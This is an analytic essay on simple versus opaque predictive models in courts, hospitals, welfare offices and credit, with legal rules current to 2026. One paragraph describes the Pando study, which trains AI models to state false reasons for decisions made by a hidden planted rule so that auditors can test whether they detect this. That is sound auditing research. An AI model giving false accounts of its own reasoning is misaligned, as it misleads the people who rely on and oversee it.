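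A higher score doesn't always mean better judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice based on several types of data, and the advice was right 75 per cent of the time. People followed correct advice or overruled wrong advice 61.8 per cent of the time when given advice alone, 63.9 per cent with written explanations, and 66.9 per cent with explanations and separate advice for each type of data.

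People improved because they followed the advice more often, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad. Overall, they overruled 28 per cent of the correct advice and 39 per cent of the wrong advice. Someone who followed every piece of advice would have scored 75 per cent, higher than the average in any group. When advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often raises their score, even a persuasive but false explanation.

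### Judging one case and auditing a model

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, argue that researchers develop most explanation methods without a clear user in mind. A parole officer reviewing a prisoner's file needs to know that day whether to trust his score. An auditor needs to know whether the model as a whole contains mistakes, and may have weeks to check, thousands of past files, and permission to run the model on invented ones.

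Nearly all these experiments test something like the officer's task. Participants saw one case at a time and were not responsible for the result. In Bell and colleagues' study, they spent about ten minutes on the entire survey. The results are good evidence against assuming that a readable model will help busy staff catch its errors, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps an auditor.

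The apartment study contains an example of auditing. To design their trick questions, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw how much the formula added for a bathroom and worked out which apartments it would badly overprice. They note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. The researchers found where the model would fail by using the same numbers that distracted participants pricing one apartment. Doctors found the asthma effect in the pneumonia data in much the same way, by reading the whole model.

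Explanations of opaque models can help auditors too. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that distinguished online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the headers of 22 per cent of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. This pattern was peculiar to the collection and would be useless elsewhere, but the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem. In another of their experiments, people without expertise used LIME to pick the better of two programs.

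An auditor who relies on explanations can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one file in 200, an auditor who reads explanations for 100 random files has only a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one affected file. Every reader of a scorecard can see the faulty line, although the auditor still has to recognise that it is wrong. She can also recompute the scores herself, so the owner can't mislead her with a doctored explanation.

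These examples show that auditors can find faults in both ways, but they are individual successes, and nobody counted the faults that went unnoticed. A controlled test needs a fault that the researchers already know about. *Pando* (2026) uses this approach by training AI models to make yes-or-no decisions by a planted rule. Some of the models also learn to give a false reason, based on facts that the real rule doesn't use. An evaluator then tries to predict each model's decisions on new cases, first from its answers and stated reasons alone and then with tools that read its internal workings. Researchers could run a similar experiment by planting the same error in a parole scorecard and in a set of boosted trees, giving auditors a week with one or the other, and counting how many find the error in each.

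## Simple and opaque models in real use

Some of the models that courts, hospitals and welfare offices use have gone wrong, and a few institutions have measured the results. Their studies depend on factors that laboratory experiments usually fix in advance, such as which outcome to predict, what score should trigger action, and whether staff consider the score at all.

### A published scorecard in court

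The foundation Arnold Ventures paid for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a public scorecard for people awaiting trial. It uses a person's age, criminal history and current charge to score the risks of missing court and of new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a risk of violent crime. A separate chart turns the scores into a recommendation. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), local officials choose what the chart recommends, so the same scores can lead to different recommendations in different counties.

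In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or demand cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county tested the PSA at these hearings in a randomised trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how staff numbered the cases in order of arrival and provided the scores only for even-numbered cases. In both groups, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job and family.

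*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, commissioners released 45 per cent on a signature when they had the scores and 58 per cent when they didn't. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But new criminal activity occurred in 28 per cent of all cases with scores and 27 per cent of those without, a gap that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial gaps didn't measurably change either.

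Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons. One is that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County, where those with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail rarely affects behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of people would misbehave if released on a signature but not if asked for bail.

If that estimate is right, even an excellent model could have achieved little. Suppose the scores change the decision in six of every 100 cases, and bail affects the behaviour of one in 20 of those people. The scores then change the behaviour of three people in 1,000, far too few for a trial of this kind to detect. Testing a model's accuracy on past records can't reveal this problem.

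#### Judge alone, judge with score, score alone

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. All came before one judge, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out, so the results may not apply to other judges. The table uses the counts from a 2024 version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper.

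| Share of cases | Judge without scores | Judge with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released, but the recommendation was bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge set bail, but the recommendation was release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The scores changed who had to pay bail more than how many people did. To judge whether these changes were improvements, the researchers had to deal with the common problem that nobody knows how the people who had to pay bail would have behaved if released on a signature.

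Random assignment fills part of the gap, because both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit a new crime if released. Suppose the judge releases 75 of every 100 people in each group. Without the scores, 18 of the 75 commit a new crime, and with them 16 do. With the scores, the judge releases two fewer people who commit a new crime and two more who don't, and so makes four fewer mistakes per 100 cases. That difference is the same no matter how the 25 people with bail would have behaved. In the real data, the difference in mistakes was close to zero.

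No group of cases was decided by the scores alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for that comparison. That range was narrow enough to show that following every recommendation would have meant more needless cash bail, with no clear reduction in new crime. The researchers prefer the judge to the scores if one needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. Llama 3, a language model the researchers asked to decide from the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

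The county's chart may be more at fault here than the scorecard. It recommended bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge without scores set it in 25 per cent. A more lenient chart would have recommended less needless bail from the same scores. The New York bail study, in which boosted trees beat judges on paper, compared them with the same number of people in jail, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

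Anyone could read the scorecard during the trial, but no one could tell from reading it that it made no difference. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that from January 2020, four years before the final results, county staff would print the scores for all eligible defendants in custody.

#### Kentucky judges and the scores they set aside

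Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in 2011, hoping to jail fewer people, and later adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report in the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* that many judges ignore the recommendations. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the early benefit had disappeared by the start of 2016 and that nobody oversees how judges use the scores. These findings come from comparing different years, so other changes in the courts may explain part of the decline.

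Judges also overrode the scores unevenly. The Intercept cites a 2019 study in which judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Testing the formula for racial gaps would not have uncovered this disparity, because it arose after the judge saw the score.

RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15 per cent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. When judges departed from a recommendation, it was often because they penalised criminal history or the grade of the charge more heavily than the tool did. Meehl's broken-leg exception is for facts the formula leaves out, and the tool already includes criminal history. These judges were mostly changing the weights, a task experts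 had done badly in the older studies.

A score can also change before it reaches the judge. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work with such tools in eight jurisdictions and found that the officers who prepare the assessments can override them too.

### Scorecards in hospitals

The seizure card that Ustun and Rudin built is now in use as 2HELPS2B. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes a three-site hospital system that added the score to its reports on brain recordings. Many of the doctors who received the reports weren't epilepsy specialists, and some low-risk patients stayed on monitors longer than they needed to. The score gave the doctors clearer guidance on how long to continue monitoring. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* reports that researchers have validated the score's predictions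 in critically ill patients and people with acute brain injuries. Accurate predictions and clearer reports do not prove that patients recover better.

The evidence on outcomes is stronger for the HEART score, a scorecard for chest pain that gives up to two points each for the patient's story, heart trace, age, risk factors and a blood test. In 2017 Judith Poldervaart and colleagues published a trial of 3,648 patients in which nine Dutch hospitals switched to the score in random order. Serious heart problems were no more common after the switch, so using the score appeared safe. But as in Dane County, the scorecard had little effect on decisions. The hospitals did not send significantly more patients home early, partly because doctors hesitated to discharge people even when their scores were low.

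### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic records, released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, as many simple models are, but Epic kept the formula secret.

Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled tests by outsiders and found an AUC of 0.65. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) explained much of the difference by changing which of the model's predictions they counted. They used data from 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis.

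| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors began tests or treatment for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Doctors usually act before a patient formally meets the definition of sepsis, and in this study they did so in 85 per cent of cases. Epic's model used antibiotic orders as predictors, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The doctor would then learn nothing new from the alert. Before doctors acted, the model ranked patients slightly worse than guessing would.

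The faults were in the choice of predictors and outcome. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute notes that Epic had defined sepsis by the treatment patients received. A complicated model built on the same choices could have failed in the same way. If the formula had been public in 2018, any doctor could have seen that it used antibiotics as a predictor and questioned that choice. Instead, hospitals used the model for years before researchers at Michigan published a large outside test in 2021. Even with a public formula, researchers would have needed such a test to measure how much harm the antibiotics predictor did.

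#### Replacing it with boosted trees

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses boosted trees and lets each hospital tune it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version was better in all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

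Epic had switched to trees, a more complicated kind of model, but it had also dealt with earlier criticisms of the model's design, and all four health systems had tuned the new version locally. Nobody tested a logistic regression with the same improvements, so we can't tell how much the trees contributed to the better results.

The comparison may also make the new version look better than it is. Doctors received alerts from the new version but not from the old one, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that counted as signs of infection in the study. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because recorded sepsis rates did not change when the new version came into use.

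Hospitals still had to deal with many false alarms. With a cut-off that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. That cut-off varied between hospitals, from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts to handle. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

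#### A poor predictor in a good trial

The old model nevertheless did well in a randomised trial in 2019 at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland. For one group of emergency patients, the doctor and a pharmacist both got an alert when the model flagged someone, while for the other group the alert stayed hidden. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that, among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with visible alerts and 3.0 hours with hidden ones. The median number of days alive and out of hospital, out of 28, was 24.1 with visible alerts and 22.5 with hidden ones.

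The trial tested the alert together with the staff's response to it. Yasir Tarabichi, who led it, says in Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions* that the care team, not the tool, saved lives. A pharmacist who gets antibiotics to a patient sooner can help even if the doctor already suspected sepsis, and the Michigan figures leave out that benefit. A simple public score with the same pharmacist might have worked as well, but no group in the trial used one. The team writes in AJMC, a journal on managed care, that after five months it seemed unethical to keep withholding the alerts. Trials that stop once the results look good tend to overstate the benefit.

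*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* is a larger study with a weaker design. It compares 14,254 hospital visits after doctors could see Epic's scores with 86,884 before. Deaths in the later group were 1.21 per cent of visits, compared with an expected 1.82 per cent. A fall of a third in all hospital deaths is a lot to attribute to one alert. Recorded sepsis fell too, which suggests that the patients or other parts of their care may also have changed.

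### Predicting cost instead of illness

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems were using to choose patients for extra help with chronic illness. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's future care. It did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Training a model to predict active chronic conditions instead of cost raised the share of Black patients in the top-scoring 3 per cent from 14 to 27 per cent.

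The fault was in the choice of outcome to predict, so a five-line scorecard for predicting cost would have had it too. The algorithm would have scored well on a benchmark because it predicted costs well. The researchers didn't need to read the formula to find the problem, but they did need to know what it predicted and to have each patient's score and medical records, information that a patient left out of the programme didn't have.

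### Robodebt

From 2016 the Australian government used a rule simpler than a scorecard to look for welfare overpayments. The scheme, known as Robodebt, took a person's income for the year from tax records, divided it by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. If the average didn't match what the person had reported, and they couldn't prove otherwise, the government demanded money back.

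Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. Her average over the year is $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the averaging rule calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in total. She owes nothing, but to prove it she might have to find payslips from years earlier.

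The government claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people in this way. In November 2019 it conceded in a court case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel" and heard evidence linking it to suicides.

The formula was wrong because an annual total can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so even accurate tax records could produce a false debt. The government made this worse by leaving people to disprove the debts.

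Because the rule was so simple, critics could explain the mistake within months of the launch, but they couldn't make the government correct it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. The tribunal didn't publish those rulings, and the government didn't appeal them and kept using the rule. Its own lawyers had raised doubts about averaging as early as 2014, in advice the public couldn't see.

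### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare office tried to build a responsible model for flagging welfare applications for investigation. The model, Smart Check, was an explainable boosting machine (EBM) with 15 predictors, which did not include gender or ethnic background. The city chose it over more opaque models and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the plan, according to Lighthouse Reports.

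According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Amsterdam first ran its welfare fraud model on recent applications without consequences for the applicants. People with non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western nationality. The city changed the weights of the training cases, which removed most of this gap, and used the new version on live applications from June to August 2023.

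In the live pilot, the errors affected Dutch nationals more than others, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and those investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem. The city dropped the model in November 2023.

The training data were part of the trouble. Caseworkers had labelled more than half of the past cases as worth investigating, but in ordinary work they flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Smart Check flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If half the training cases and 7 per cent of real applicants deserved investigation, and the predictors worked equally well in both groups, then a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real chance of about 9 per cent:

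(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096, and 0.096 / 1.096 = 0.087

Raising the cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations. But it would not have fixed the labels, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation, and it might not have fixed the new bias.

The city also had to choose what counted as fair. By its figures, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch applicants. But of the applicants it flagged, 33 per cent of the non-Dutch and 40 per cent of the Dutch were flagged wrongly. The city decided to equalise the first measure because needless investigations hurt people. Anyone can read an EBM's curves, but reading them doesn't settle which measure of fairness to use.

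The city apparently didn't learn about any of this from the model's readable curves before the pilot. It found the problems by counting errors in each group and limited the harm by stopping the pilot. It also gave Lighthouse its code and ran the journalists' tests on records it couldn't legally share. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), an earlier Dutch system for childcare benefits learned from its own results with no meaningful human oversight and kept flagging non-Dutch nationals more often.

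### Why more accuracy may change little

A model can improve outcomes only through the decisions it changes, so roughly

improvement = share of decisions changed × average benefit of each change

Comparisons on past records help estimate how often a changed decision would be right, but not how often staff would follow the model or how much good the new decision would do. In Dane County, both the rate of following the model and the benefit seem to have been small. At MetroHealth, the response to an alert was fast and the treatment worked, so even a weak model could be useful.

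A small advantage in AUC matters less when people often ignore a model's recommendations or when the decision rarely changes what happens. Suppose boosted trees and a scorecard give different bail recommendations in 10 per cent of cases, judges follow 70 per cent of recommendations, and the bail decision changes the behaviour of one person in 20. Even if the trees are right every time the two disagree, using them changes the behaviour of at most 3.5 people in 1,000. A similar advantage could matter far more in a hospital if patients usually got the recommended treatment and it usually worked.

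No published trial seems to have randomly assigned a simple model and an opaque one to the same high-stakes task. The trials at Dane County and MetroHealth compared a model with no model, and the two versions of Epic's model differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of simplicity. One obstacle is that such a trial would have to be large. A court would need about 30,000 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in new crime from 27 to 26 per cent.

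A court would need far fewer cases if it ran both models on every case and randomised only those in which their recommendations differed. If they differed in 10 per cent of cases, an overall difference of one percentage point in outcomes would become ten points among those cases. The court would then need about 300 cases in each group, which would take roughly 6,000 hearings in total. This would show which model's recommendations worked better, but not whether judges trust one model more or notice its mistakes sooner. To test that, the court would have to assign whole courtrooms to one model or the other for months and record every override and every error discovered.

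## Rules for when an opaque model may be used

Counties that buy rearrest scores and banks that buy credit scores rarely have to show that a simpler model would have done worse. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin makes two proposals to change this. The stronger one would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Selling the opaque model anyway could then count as false advertising. The weaker one would let companies sell opaque models but require them to report how accurate readable models are at the same task.

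Rudin expects the ban to stop companies from selling rearrest models and possibly credit scores. She accepts that too broad a ban could drive companies out of fields where machine learning might help. The reporting duty carries less of that risk, because the buyer still decides whether the extra accuracy is worth having. It also forces the seller to try the simpler methods.

### Who has to search, and who checks

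Nobody can prove that a problem has no accurate simple model. CORELS can prove that a rule list is the best one for a given set of candidate conditions, but someone may later think of a better condition. A ban on opaque models therefore has to specify who must search for a simple one and how thoroughly.

The seller of an opaque model has the data needed to look for a simple model that performs as well, but also has a reason not to look hard. It could, for instance, fit a plain linear formula and report that it did poorly. Critics have a reason to look hard but lack the seller's data. Researchers could match COMPAS with a three-rule list only because ProPublica had obtained the Broward County scores. A workable rule might require the seller to fit several named methods, such as a scorecard, an optimised small tree and an additive model, with as much tuning as its own model received. Outsiders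 could then try to do better on the same records in a secure setting.

The law would also have to define "readable". Rudin wants a broad definition that varies from field to field, and says that with such a definition she has not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needs a fully opaque model. But a broad definition could also let a company present an additive model with 200 curves as readable, although no defendant could work out a score from it.

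Someone other than the seller has to check the figures, because Epic's first sepsis model was much less accurate in outside tests than Epic had reported. An independent tester should use recent records that the seller has not seen, from the place where the model will be used. The tester should also refit the simple models, in case the seller fitted them carelessly. This is expensive for one county, but a state could do it once for all its courts.

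### What counts as equally accurate

Two models almost never perform identically, so a ban on opaque models needs a performance margin. Suppose a tester runs an opaque model and a scorecard on 10,000 past loans, of which 1,000 ended in default, and each model flags 1,000 borrowers. These figures and the prices that follow are invented.

| | Opaque model | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults caught | 450 | 430 |
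| Defaults missed | 550 | 570 |
| False alarms | 550 | 570 |

The gap of 20 is partly due to chance. If both models catch the same 400 defaults, the opaque model alone catches another 50, and the scorecard alone catches another 30, then the uncertainty comes from the 80 defaults that only one model catches. The standard error of the gap is about √80, or 8.9, so the true gap could plausibly be from 2 to 38 defaults per 10,000 loans.

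If a law treated two models as equal whenever a test found no clear difference between them, the verdict would depend on the size of the test. With a quarter as many loans and the same pattern, the gap would be 5 defaults, with a plausible range from −4 to 14, and the models would count as equal. A better law would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require a test large enough to show whether the models are within it. With a limit of 40 defaults per 10,000 loans, the scorecard would pass, but with a limit of 10, the tester would need more loans to decide.

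To set the limit, a regulator has to put a price on the gap. Suppose each default caught saves the bank €3,000 and each false alarm costs it €300 in lost business. The opaque model catches 20 more defaults and raises 20 fewer false alarms, so its advantage is

20 × €3,000 + 20 × €300 = €66,000

Using the scorecard instead of the opaque model costs the bank €6.60 more per applicant, before the cost of the software. The regulator can ask whether giving each applicant a score they can check is worth €6.60. If the opaque model also costs €80,000 more to license and test, the bank would save money by using the scorecard.

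The answer could be very different in a hospital, where an extra catch can save a life if the treatment works. If the treatment always worked, 20 extra catches would save 20 lives, which few people would give up for a readable score. If it worked for one patient in ten, they would save two lives, which may still be enough to justify the opaque model. An average also doesn't show who bears the loss, so the tester should report the gap separately for each large group of people.

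### When errors in use cancel the gap

The opaque model makes 450 catches, 20 more than the scorecard, and those 20 are 4.4 per cent of its total. If mistakes in everyday use make the opaque model lose 20 more catches than the scorecard loses, its advantage disappears.

Typing mistakes are one possible cause. Rudin reports that they seem to be common in COMPAS forms and have sometimes determined bail decisions. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, as she supposes, 73 per cent of 130-item forms would contain at least one mistake, compared with 5 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵) of five-item forms.

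Most of those mistakes won't change a decision. If the opaque model in the example needs 130 hand-entered items, about 328 of the 450 cases it catches have a mistake in the file, compared with about 21 of the scorecard's 430. If a third of those 21 drop below the cut-off, because one wrong line out of five matters a lot, the scorecard catches 423. The opaque model would have to lose 27 of its 328, or about 8 per cent, to fall to the same level. One wrong answer among 130 usually moves a score only slightly, so the loss could easily be smaller.

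The calculation also assumes that the test files were cleaner than the files in daily use. If the same clerks filled in both with the same care, the figure of 450 already includes the effect of their mistakes, and subtracting that effect again would count it twice. A bank that takes its inputs directly from account records avoids typing mistakes, though the records can be wrong in other ways. A county that relies on questionnaires should test both models on the forms as its staff fill them in.

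Mistakes can be unfair to individuals even if they leave the totals unchanged. Rudin notes that two people with identical histories can get different bail decisions because a clerk made a typo in one person's form. If the model is a five-line scorecard, the defendant has a good chance of spotting the mistake.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Some ethicists object that a preference for simple models would harm patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century without being sure why it works. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Doctors also often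 cannot explain how they reached their own judgments.

On this view, a hospital should treat a model like a drug. It should test the model for one stated use, compare it with current care in a trial, restrict it to that use and keep checking the results. In the asthma case, models gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. The same critics point out that this prediction was correct for patients who received the usual intensive care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who could safely go home, because nobody had tested it for that purpose.

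A test on past records would not have revealed the mistake. Doctors noticed it because one of the models had produced a rule they could read.

The objection applies only when the opaque model is more accurate. If a scorecard is equally accurate, patients lose nothing when a hospital uses it, so the hospital could accept the objection and still obey Rudin's ban. Few opaque models have met the standard implied by the comparison with drugs. For example, hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model years before researchers published a large outside test of it.

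The comparison works less well outside medicine. A doctor who prescribes lithium can see whether the patient improves and stop the drug if not. A court that detains a man because of his score never finds out whether he would have returned for trial.

Other philosophers reply that an accurate prediction helps a patient only if the doctor interprets it correctly and the patient accepts the advice, so a less accurate but readable model might lead to better health. It might, but in the experiments with apartment prices and school results, people did not make noticeably better use of the readable models. A hospital that gives up accuracy for this reason should test whether its doctors do better with the readable model.

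### Gaming and trade secrets

Some model owners fear that people would game a public model. In reply, Rudin cites an argument from work on product ratings that publishing accurate ratings encourages companies to make better products.

Her reply is convincing when the predictor helps cause the outcome. A borrower who pays off a debt to raise his score also becomes safer to lend to. Her reply fails when the predictor is only a sign of the outcome. Suppose a tax office finds that expense claims in round numbers are three times as likely to be false. If it publishes that rule, cheats will claim €1,013 instead of €1,000, and the rule will stop working without anyone having become more honest.

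The risk that people will game a model is a good reason to keep some fraud checks secret from the public, though not from a court or an auditor. It is a poor reason to hide a parole score based on age and past arrests, since a prisoner can't change either. It also doesn't justify using a complicated model, because an office can keep a simple rule secret just as easily.

The argument from investment is harder to dismiss. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if a free rule did the same job, and Rudin sees no obvious way to profit from a three-rule list. She suggests paying the developer a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public, which she thinks would appeal to academics and charitable foundations. A foundation funded the Public Safety Assessment in a similar way. But a lump sum pays only for building the model, and someone also has to refit it as crime,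 policing or medical care changes. A state could pay for refitting under a separate contract.

Companies can also profit from secret models whether or not the predictions are good. Rudin notes that a prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing mistake in a score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. She also describes BreezoMeter, a private air-quality model that Google used during the California wildfires of 2018. It rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency had a free, well-tested index that would have been reliable. One failure doesn't show that secret models are generally worse, but outsiders can't find out what caused this one.

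Investors need more protection when a model is expensive to build. The Swedish heart-risk network required more than 260,000 heart traces linked to death certificates, and a company might not pay for such work if rivals could copy the result. A county can fit a rule list to its own arrest records for almost nothing, so the public gains very little from keeping the list secret.

### What the law requires in December 2026

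American credit law and the EU's data protection and AI laws require explanations, which an organisation may give for an opaque model. None of these laws requires anyone to use a simple model.

#### Credit refusals in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued a circular confirming that this duty covers lenders that use "black box" models, according to RegReport's *Bureau clarifies that complex algorithms in credit models still subject to ECOA* (2022). Under a second circular, described in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023), lenders may not rely on the checklist of reasons on the Bureau's sample forms if those reasons don't accurately reflect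 why they refused the applicant.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The circular only interpreted the Act, so lenders still have to give reasons.

A lender with a scorecard can meet this duty by listing the lines on which the applicant lost the most points. A lender with boosted trees needs a post hoc explanation. Different explanation methods can produce different reasons, so the lender may struggle to show that the reasons it gave are accurate. A simple model therefore makes compliance easier, though the law does not require one.

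#### The woman refused a phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that computers make about them without human involvement. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate or complete. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a ruling of 27 February 2025 that settles part of this question.

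A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had calculated her score, it said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court listed what she would need in order to check the result:

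- the personal data that the firm had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers

With that list she could have audited the score, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled only that she has a right to a plain-language explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The words "actually applied" partly address Rudin's concern, because they bar the firm from offering a plausible account of a different calculation. The firm also can't refuse to explain its model on the grounds that it is too complex.

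The Court held that a complex formula, or a detailed account of every step, is not a sufficient explanation, because most people couldn't understand it. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm can do this with an opaque model by changing the data and running the model again. For example, it could tell an applicant that she would have qualified with €1,000 less debt. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person, and that such a statement doesn't help anyone allow for facts the model leaves out. The statement also describes only one way to get a different result, so the applicant may never learn that another part of the calculation was unreasonable.

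The ruling also limits trade secrecy. A firm that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's and may still keep the information, such as a formula, from the applicant. Austrian law generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court found that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

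#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include systems for credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement. The main rule on openness, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, is that such a system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. A seller could try to meet this standard with boosted trees and good instructions.

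Another provision, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, lets people ask an organisation for a clear explanation when it bases a decision on the output of one of these systems and the decision seriously affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help someone whose loan officer made the final choice after seeing a score. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, the new right is unlikely to add much, partly because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

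It is not clear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that most of the Act began to apply in August 2026, and lawmakers did not postpone this right. But the amending law (Council of the European Union, 2026) delays the rules that define which systems are high-risk and the duties of their makers and users. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before December 2027.

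If a company puts a high-risk system into use before the new start date, the Act will cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private lender that launches an opaque score in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid these duties indefinitely, though its duties under the GDPR would still apply.

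Once the duties apply, the instructions for a high-risk system must include its accuracy and the factors that could reduce it. Rudin's second proposal would add a figure that the duties don't require, the accuracy a scorecard would have had on the same cases.
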